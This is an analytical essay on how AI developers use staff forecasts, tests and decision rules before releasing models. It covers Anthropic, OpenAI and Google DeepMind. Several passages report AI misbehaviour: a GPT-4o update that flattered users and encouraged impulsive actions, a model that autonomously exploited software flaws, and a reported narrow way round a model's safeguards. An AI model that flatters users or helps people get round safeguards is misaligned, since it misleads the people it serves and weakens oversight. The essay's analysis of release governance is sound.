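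The replacement question needs resolution criteria. Anthropic had to contact five people because "drop-in replacement" meant different things to different people. Naming real work would make the question answerable, as in "Within three months, will the model complete at least 10 of these 20 week-long tasks without help?" The tasks could come from work that new researchers had recently finished, and someone outside the survey could judge the results. A separate question would have to cover the pace of progress, since a model can speed up research without replacing anybody.

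Participants should then give a percentage in private. If some answers look inconsistent, everyone can discuss them and answer again, as in the IDEA procedure. Both the five people who said yes about Opus 4.6 and the eleven who said no would have had a chance to change their minds. Anthropic could publish both rounds, and the difference between them would show how much of the disagreement had been about wording.

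The company should also write down what it will do with the result before anyone answers. For example, it could commit to running the 20 tasks itself before the release if the median is above 10%, or if any three people are above 40%. The company would then respond to people's worries with a test rather than a conversation about why they are worried. Such a rule does not need to make the decision automatically.

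Finally, someone has to check the answers three months later. Redwood Research wanted a third party to run such surveys, ideally in the same way at every AI company, and that third party could also score the answers. With five releases a year and three questions per release, each regular participant would make 15 forecasts a year. That is too few to measure anyone's calibration precisely, but enough to notice if the whole group consistently expects too little.

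## Forecasts and staff warnings before releases at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's surveys asked staff what a model could do. OpenAI's best-known misjudgement before a release concerned how many people would use one.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 so quietly that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had happened. This account comes from *Inside the chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023), an Atlantic article based on ten interviews with current and former staff. One employee said some of those who knew had started a betting pool on how many people would use the tool in its first week (quoted in Willison, 2023). The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president tweeted that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days.

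The model's ability can hardly explain the surprise. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says the company had finished training the stronger GPT-4 in August and was already testing it. The bettors underestimated how many people would want a chatbot that was free and easy to use.

Every guess was at least ten times too low, so any average of them would have been too. If ten people had bet independently, each equally likely to guess too high or too low, all ten would have guessed too low about one time in 1,000. Nobody has reported how many people took part, but a shared error is much more likely than bad luck.

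A betting pool also doesn't show what people think about unlikely outcomes. Someone who expected 20,000 users but saw a 5% chance of a million would sensibly have bet near 20,000. A better question would have been "What is the chance that more than a million people use it in the first week?" Even a few answers of 5% would have given OpenAI a reason to tell its safety staff about the launch.

### Forecasting a race before GPT-4

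Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI worried about "acceleration risk", the risk that the release could set off a race in which developers lowered their safety standards and powerful AI arrived sooner. It recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and how OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete indicators of this risk.

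The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the release by another six months and publicising it less than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of this risk, and did not take the extra six months. It doesn't explain how the forecasts affected its decision. It was sceptical about quiet launches because it had learned from recent releases that they do little when anyone can easily use a new ability. ChatGPT was presumably the main example.

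The exercise was well designed. The forecasters had proven records, and they compared different ways of releasing the same model, which is what an executive needs. They also considered how competitors would react, which Google's internal forecasting contest, held at about the same time, left out.

The published result is much less useful because it gives only the direction of each effect. Suppose that after a March launch there was a 60% chance that a rival would rush out a model within a year. A delay that lowered the chance to 58% and one that lowered it to 30% would both "reduce acceleration", but only the second might justify waiting six months. OpenAI published no probabilities and didn't say how many forecasters it had asked. It disclosed more about the 50 or more experts who tested the model for dangers, listing their fields and warning that most had ties to English-speaking, Western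 countries.

Nobody can check the forecasts about a delay, because the delay never happened. Forecasts about the March launch could have been scored, but it is harder to work out what the launch caused. For example, Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public a week after GPT-4 came out, but it had already announced Bard in February. OpenAI described its approach to forecasting acceleration as experimental.

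### Predicting when models will pass a test

Google DeepMind chose questions that are easier to settle. For its 2024 paper "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities", it commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would pass its tests of dangerous abilities. Passing a test is a much more precisely defined event than "acceleration". It also depends less on how the company releases any one model, so forecasters can worry less about which release they are forecasting.

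A forecast of a date can be scored as several yes-or-no forecasts, some of which resolve early. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a model will pass within one year, 50% within two years and 80% within four, and the first model passes after 18 months. The Brier scores are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04. The company learns the first score after 12 months and the other two after 18, so it can judge its forecasters without waiting four years.

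The company can also work backwards from such a forecast to decide when to start building safeguards. If they take nine months to build and the company accepts a 20% chance of finishing too late, it needs them within a year and has to start within three months. If it plans around the median date, two years away, it can wait 15 months but has a 50% chance of finishing too late.

The forecasters may also expect progress to come later than it does, as superforecasters did in Todd's comparison, so a developer that relies on them should probably start earlier than their forecasts imply.

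When a model passes also depends on the software around it and on who runs the test. A rival's model may have the ability long before anyone tests it. The resolution criteria therefore need to specify whose models count, who tests them and how hard the testers try.

### The testers who found GPT-4o "slightly off"

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

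OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the rollout, is unusually frank about the decision to launch. The company had three main kinds of evidence about the model's everyday behaviour:

| Evidence before launch | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | No, because none of those used to approve launches tracked it |
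| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Hardly, because people often like agreement |
| Hands-on sessions by expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly off" | Partly, because testers noticed a change in tone but didn't name the problem |

OpenAI had an update that scored well but drew a few subjective complaints. It decided to launch the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

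OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The user trial then judged the update partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of good advice would do well in such a trial, so the good result could not rule out sycophancy.

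A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel that something is off in 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. Suppose also that sound updates do well in the user trial 90% of the time and faulty ones only 20% of the time. If testers complain and the trial then goes well, the chance of a fault is 9%. If the fault is one that users enjoy, and faulty updates do well 80% of the time, the same evidence leaves a 28% chance of a fault, and the executive should be more concerned.

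The testers' complaint that the model felt "slightly off" was also easy to set aside because it was hard to weigh against a percentage of satisfied users. OpenAI could have asked each tester privately, "What is the chance that we will withdraw this update within two weeks?" An answer of 30% from several experienced testers would have been hard to ignore, and the company would have learned the outcome within days. The forecasts might have prompted someone to look for the fault, though they would not have identified it. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

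Users found the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its rules to require explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch. OpenAI also committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials look good. It promised tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers who give direct feedback.

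This is an improvement, because testers' concerns can now stop a launch without a statistic to support them. But OpenAI didn't specify how many testers have to object, or how strongly. It also didn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so nobody can tell how reliably their unease predicts a faulty update. With the invented numbers above, testers would complain about 6 faulty updates and 13 or 14 sound ones in every 100, so more than two-thirds of the blocks would be false alarms. That is acceptable if a block means another week of testing, but if it means abandoning months of work, executives will soon find reasons to overrule the testers.

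### Forecasts in OpenAI's safety frameworks

OpenAI had given forecasts a formal role in its work on catastrophic risks more than a year before the GPT-4o update. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required a dedicated team to forecast changes in risk and report every month to the company's leaders, its board and an internal Safety Advisory Group. The framework rated the risk from cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy as low, medium, high or critical.

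A forecast alone could trigger safeguards. If OpenAI expected a model to reach high risk in any category, it had to strengthen security by the time the model got there, because such protections take a long time to build. In one hypothetical example, the team discovers a better way to prompt a model, and new projections put the next model at critical cyber risk within six months. The team asks for an urgent review, and OpenAI stops developing that model until it has enough safeguards.

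The framework didn't define how likely an outcome had to be before it counted as "forecasted". If the team put the chance of critical risk within six months at 15%, an executive who took the word to mean "more likely than not" would do nothing, while one who wanted time to prepare for a disaster would start work immediately. A rule of this kind needs a probability threshold, which should be lower when the harm is greater or the safeguards take longer to build.

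OpenAI issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. In August 2026 the company faced a real case that resembled its old example. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of test results. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described the evidence as preliminary. It said that this evidence and a recent security incident had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training.

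The team in the 2023 example had six months' notice because it was forecasting a model that did not exist yet. The August announcement relied on tests of a model that OpenAI already had. OpenAI may have made earlier forecasts privately, but a company that learns of a danger only from such tests has much less time to prepare.

In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) says the earlier framework remains the foundation of its approach. The company estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. It still decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" that draws on test results and expert opinion.

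When OpenAI accepts a risk, it has to write down why, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Those conditions would make good signposts for a staff workshop if they were specific, such as "an outside team gets round the safeguards in under a day". Before the launch, staff could also estimate how likely each one is.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version since May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, and sets a lower "alert threshold" for each. This threshold is an implicit forecast that a model reaching it might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. Google can set these thresholds using test results, expert assessments and other information.

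The gap between the two levels has to cover all the progress that could happen between assessments, so its size depends on how quickly models are expected to improve. Anthropic's capability index illustrates the scale, although Google doesn't use it for this purpose. The index had been rising by 13.6 points a year when Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend. With six months between assessments, a gap based on the trend alone would be 6.8 points. A gap that also covered a 5.8-point jump would be 12.6 points.

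Google can test more often or adjust its thresholds if progress speeds up. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If Google decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was too cautious, but it could also repeat NASA's mistake with the booster seals, where officials reinterpreted a warning as a safety margin. Google could reduce this danger by having experts write down, before they see the results, what evidence would justify a change.

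Two other provisions make staff expectations important. To judge whether its models are close to automating AI research, Google may use information about how much AI is speeding up its own work. If that information includes employees' estimates, it will have the same problems as Anthropic's surveys. Google also considers what rival models can do, because releasing a model with a dangerous ability adds less risk if a similar model with few safeguards is already available. This gives staff who favour a launch a reason to overestimate rival models, so forecasts of those models' abilities also need resolution criteria.

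### A forecast required in Europe

The clearest forecasting duty is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among its 29 signatories. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models must sort each major risk into tiers, then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

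The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may also draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Joint forecasts would include people who have seen different models and work towards different launch dates, which should make their errors less correlated. But the forecasters would all still work for companies that gain from later estimates, because a more distant danger requires fewer safeguards now. The signatories met in July 2026, and CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* mentions monitoring after release but no joint forecasts.

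The code doesn't specify whom a developer should ask, so one analyst could write the estimate in an afternoon. The developer should instead collect private answers from 20 employees and several outsiders and attach them all, since a single range of dates would hide any disagreement.

The public can't yet check OpenAI's estimates because the public summary of its European framework, released in May 2026, contains no dates. The summary's top tier for cyberattacks closely resembles the critical level in OpenAI's 2023 framework. Ten weeks after publishing the summary, OpenAI could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The Astra results were an early test of whatever date OpenAI had given for that tier. OpenAI has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, and at each review it could publish the previous year's estimates next to what its models had done since.

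## Using divided expectations to decide on a release

The executive in the invented company now has eight estimates of the chance that the new model will complete at least half of the month-long projects: 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 30% and 40%. Their mean is 12.9%, their median is 6.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds converts to a probability of 8.4%. The choice of average can change the release decision.

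### When the choice of average decides

Suppose an unprepared release costs 100 units if the jump is real and nothing if it isn't. A four-week delay, in which staff strengthen the safeguards, costs 10 units either way and removes the harm. If the chance of a jump is p, release costs 100p on average, so delay is better when

100p > 10

which means when p is above 10%. By the mean, release has an expected cost of 12.9, so the company should delay. By the other two averages, release costs only 8.4 or 6.5, so it should go ahead.

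An executive should choose between the mean and the median before seeing the answers. Otherwise, they can pick whichever supports the decision they wanted and give a respectable reason for it. The mean is the better default when a missed jump is ten times as bad as an unnecessary delay because, unlike the median, it responds to the highest answers.

The break-even point depends on more than the two costs. In general it is

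cost of the delay / harm that the delay prevents

If four weeks of work would prevent only half of the harm, the break-even point is 10 / 50, or 20%. All three averages fall below it, so release is the better choice. If the harm is 300 units and the delay prevents all of it, the break-even point is 10 / 300, or 3.3%. All three averages are above that, so delay is better. Arguing about the averages is worthwhile only when they fall on different sides of the break-even point.

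### What a test is worth

The company could also find out more before it decides. Health economists call the upper limit on the value of doing so the expected value of perfect information. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* defines it as the most a healthcare system would pay for a decision with no uncertainty.

If the executive uses the mean, a 12.9% chance of a jump, the best choice without a test is to delay, at a cost of 10. With a perfect test, the company would delay only if the test revealed a jump, and would otherwise release at no cost. The expected cost falls to 1.3, so the test is worth about 8.7. No test in this example can be worth more than 9, and a perfect test is worth that much when the chance of a jump is exactly 10%, where releasing and delaying have the same expected cost.

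Real tests can be wrong. Suppose the model attempts ten more of the 20 projects, drawn at random, with the outside tester's software. The model has a 90% chance of finishing five or more if the jump is real, and a 10% chance if it isn't.

| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a jump before the test | 12.9% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Better choice before the test | Delay | Release | Release |
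| Value of a perfect test | 8.7 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Value of the ten-project test | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Chance of a jump if the model finishes five or more | 57% | 45% | 38% |
| Chance of a jump if it finishes fewer | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The averages lead to different decisions about the release, but the test is worth running under all of them, and after either result they would all lead to the same decision. The delay caused by testing also matters. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, which deals with toxicity tests for chemicals, considers a test's duration as well as its price. If a four-week delay loses 10 units, a week of testing loses about 2.5, which is still less than the test is worth under any of the averages.

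### Facts, models of the world and values

A test helps only if people disagree about something it can measure. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that structured disagreement matters more than consensus. They want decision-makers to know whether experts differ over facts, over theories of how the world works, or over values. This is needed even with better definitions and shared data because, as the review notes, people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

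In the invented company, the engineer who answered 40% and the test engineer who answered 3% disagree about a fact. One has watched the model finish a database migration, and the other thinks the first three projects were easy. The organiser can check that this is the real dispute by asking both what they would answer after each possible result of the ten-project test:

| | Answer now | If the model finishes five or more | If it finishes fewer |
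|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 40% | 86% | 7% |
| Test engineer | 3% | 22% | 0.3% |

Either result would put both of them on the same side of the 10% line. Their answers also imply that the engineer sees about a 42% chance of a good result and the test engineer about 12%, so within a week the company will have some evidence about whose picture of the model was better. If the engineer would stay at 40% whatever the result, the dispute would be about something else and the organiser would need a different test.

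The customer manager and the misuse analyst might both accept that the jump is real and still disagree about the delay, because the manager thinks outsiders need months to find new uses and the analyst thinks fraudsters need days. Testing the model won't settle that disagreement, but records of the last launch might help, since they show when the first new kind of fraud appeared.

For each of the big disputes about AI, Sarma and colleagues set out the opposing positions, the evidence and what would resolve it. The dispute over how fast AI will change the economy is the hardest to resolve in advance, because settling it may require watching much more capable systems meet real obstacles. A developer has the same difficulty with its users on a smaller scale, which is one reason to run a partner trial.

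Other colleagues may agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to delay. If the product manager counts the harm as 50 units and the policy adviser counts it as 300, the product manager will delay only if the probability of harm is above 20%, and the policy adviser if it is above 3.3%. More testing won't resolve this disagreement. The organiser should ask separately how bad people think the harm and a delay would be, because otherwise people who want a delay may express that by raising their probabilities. The executive should then decide openly how to weigh harm to outsiders against lost sales.

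### Rules for a divided group

Under **majority voting**, each person compares their own probability with the 10% line. Two of the eight are above it, one is exactly on it and five are below, so the majority favours release. The median always falls on the same side of the line as such a majority. The best argument for majority voting is that it is simple and hard to manipulate, since an extreme view counts no more than any other. It works well when most people would recognise a real danger and few would see one that doesn't exist.

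That condition often fails, which is the theory behind Greenblatt's objection to Anthropic's old rule. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that the share of "yes" votes needed for action should lie between how often individuals say yes when the danger is absent and how often they say yes when it is real, so a majority threshold is right only if one half lies between those two rates.

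**Minority trigger.** Suppose 40% of staff would recognise a real jump. The table shows how often a group of eight would call for a delay if its members judged independently.

| "Yes" answers needed | Real jumps caught | False alarms if 5% wrongly say yes | False alarms if 20% wrongly say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 34% | 83% |
| 2 | 89% | 6% | 50% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.6% | 20% |
| 5 (a majority) | 17% | Almost none | 1% |

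If one release in ten is a real jump and the costs are as before, a trigger of two has the lowest average cost when wrong answers are rare, at 2.5 units per release compared with 8.4 for a majority rule. When wrong answers are common, a trigger of three is best, at 5.7 units compared with 8.5 for a majority rule. Shared errors would make every rule less reliable.

The evidence from medicine is encouraging. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. On average, a radiologist alone recalled 76% of the patients who had cancer and 34% of those who didn't. With one trigger, simulated groups of five recalled 86% of the patients with cancer, with about the same rate of false alarms as a single radiologist. With a higher trigger, they matched a single radiologist's detection rate but cut false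 alarms to 23%. The researchers could set these triggers because they knew the true diagnosis for each patient. An AI developer has only a handful of past releases to learn from, so its first trigger will be partly a guess.

The wording of the question matters as much as the number of votes. None of the eight thinks a jump is more likely than not, so a vote on that would make them look unanimous. If the question were "Should we delay?", people would take into account how bad a disaster would be and say yes more readily, so the trigger would have to be higher. A trigger based on probabilities, such as "at least two answers above 25%", avoids some of this confusion.

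**The average.** An average reflects both how many people are worried and how worried they are, and the executive can compare it directly with the break-even point. But if the engineer had said 15% instead of 40%, the mean would have been 9.8% and the company would have gone ahead with the release. The executive may therefore be relying on one person's memory of one database migration without knowing it.

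Someone who distrusts all eight numbers can ignore them and choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad. Release could lead to a loss of 100 and delay to a loss of at most 10, so they would choose delay. This rule gives the best protection against a danger that everyone has underestimated. Its weakness, as with the refinery upgrade, is that it ignores how likely the harm is. A company that followed it would delay every release, and ten unnecessary delays would add up to the same loss as one disaster.

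Sarma and colleagues describe this problem for governments. Harm from too little preparation is vivid and easy to trace, while harm from too much caution is scattered and slow to appear, so people tend to underestimate it. The argument that disasters do more harm than precautions can therefore be used to justify almost any precaution. They suggest looking for actions that are useful across many futures. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish five strategies for doing this, including protecting against only the worst case and choosing whatever helps without backfiring. The choice of strategy can change how an action rates. In their pilot, mobilising institutions did well under most strategies, but qualified in just 4% of scenarios under one that counted only measures able to stop a crisis.

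For a release, letting a worried minority trigger a test seems better than using any of these rules alone. A false alarm then delays the launch by a week instead of stopping it, and the minority gets evidence about its concern but no veto. If nobody triggers a test, the decision can be based on the mean estimate.

### Options between release and refusal

Much of the conflict between the averages comes from having only two options. Suppose a four-week partner trial costs 4 units in lost sales and reduces the harm from a real jump from 100 to 30. Its expected cost is 4 + 30p:

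| Expected cost | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 12.9 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Partner trial | 7.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Delay | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The trial is the best option whenever the chance of a jump is between 5.7% and 20%, so it is best here under all three averages. Under the median, it is only slightly better than general release, and it would lose that advantage if it were slightly more expensive.

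Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known real example. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It committed up to $100 million of free use, limited partners to cybersecurity work, and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

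Anthropic says it held the model back from the public largely because of its cyber capabilities. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, nearly always without human guidance. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Both attackers and defenders could use this skill, so Anthropic gave defenders access to the model first.

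Anthropic does not attribute its decision to hold the model back to its staff survey, which was about research work, or to a requirement of its safety policy. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi finds it alarming that the policy did not account for such a danger, and somewhat reassuring that Anthropic held the model back anyway. Staff estimates would have added little to evidence this strong, because software makers could check the flaws themselves. Estimates are more useful when tests leave the danger in doubt.

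Restricted release can also do good that refusing to release would prevent. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The flaws still had to be checked and patched, which Anthropic described as the new bottleneck. Anthropic also expected the head start to be temporary, with many rivals having comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

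The way the restriction ended shows why a developer should define the conditions for lifting one in advance. Anthropic had said that general release would require safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. On 2 June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built robust enough safeguards. One week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with new safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, and Anthropic called them substantially more effective than any earlier model's. They may well have been good enough, but "highly robust" is not a measurable standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards met it or Anthropic lowered it.

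Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a narrow way round the safeguards, which exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had already warned that such narrow methods would exist, and it relied on monitoring to catch serious misuse. If its account is right, the two sides disagreed less about the facts than about how large a gap in the safeguards justifies withdrawing a model. The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

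Anthropic has since added more options between full release and no release. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work. These options let a divided group argue about who should get access first, which is easier to settle than whether anyone should get it at all.

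### Commitments made before the answers arrive

Developers' capability thresholds are examples of what Mengesha and colleagues call "if-then commitments", which settle who will act and how without anyone having to predict when. The condition is their weak point, because published thresholds differ between developers, outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one, and a dispute over whether it has can block the response.

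Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. They also warn against tripwires that set off a response automatically, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and people disputed what each one meant when it arrived. A company can follow both recommendations by matching the size of its commitment to the quality of the evidence. If a few staff give worried answers, the company should commit to a test, and it can commit to more if the test result is clear.

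The invented company could write down four rules before it sends out the questionnaire:

1. If at least two people answer above 25%, the ten-project test goes ahead.
2. If the model finishes five or more projects, only partners get it at first. If it finishes fewer, general release goes ahead as planned.
3. If the trigger isn't met, the mean decides, with a break-even point of 10%.
4. The executive may make an exception, but must send the reasons to the board before the launch.

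With the eight answers above, the first rule applies. Suppose the model then finishes exactly five projects. Someone will argue that two of them were easy, or that the outside tester's software was unusually good. They may be right, but the company has already decided how to treat a result of five, and an executive who wants to count it as four has to say so in writing. The fourth rule matters because keeping to the plan could be a mistake if circumstances change, for example if a rival releases a similar model without safeguards in the meantime.

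Staff with a stake in the launch may answer just below a cut-off to avoid setting off the trigger, so the company should let answers from people with no stake be enough to set it off.

### Who should see minority views

The executive should receive the eight probabilities, the reasons for them, and the observation that would change each person's mind. An executive can dismiss "one participant was concerned" much more easily than "40%, because the model finished a four-day migration alone, and I would drop to 7% if it failed most of the new projects".

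The staff who run the safeguards also need the minority's reasons, because they can often act on a warning even if the executive rejects it, for example by watching for the kind of fraud that worries the misuse analyst. Whenever the executive goes ahead with the release after a trigger, the board, or an outside evaluator with access to the company, should see the reasons too, so that the executive isn't the only person who knows about the overruled warning.

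### What to record

To score the forecasts later, the company needs a file that nobody can change after the launch. It should contain:

- the exact questions and their resolution criteria
- each person's first and final probabilities, with dates
- what each person had seen of the model by then, and in what setup
- which release option each forecast assumed
- the costs, the average and the triggers that the executive chose beforehand
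- the test results, the decision and the reasons for any exception

The file should include at least a few questions that can be resolved whichever option the company chooses. It should also include the company's own public predictions, worded precisely enough to be proved wrong. For example, Anthropic's June forecast about its rivals covers December 2026 to June 2027, but nobody can score it until someone defines how many rivals count as "many" and what makes a model comparable.

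The organiser should score forecasts and decisions separately. Releasing a model at an estimated risk of 6.5% can be reasonable even if the jump turns out to be real, and a lucky launch doesn't show that the two worried colleagues were wrong. After five or six releases, the organiser can use the saved answers to work out which rule would have caught the real jumps, and how many weeks of unnecessary delay or testing it would have caused.
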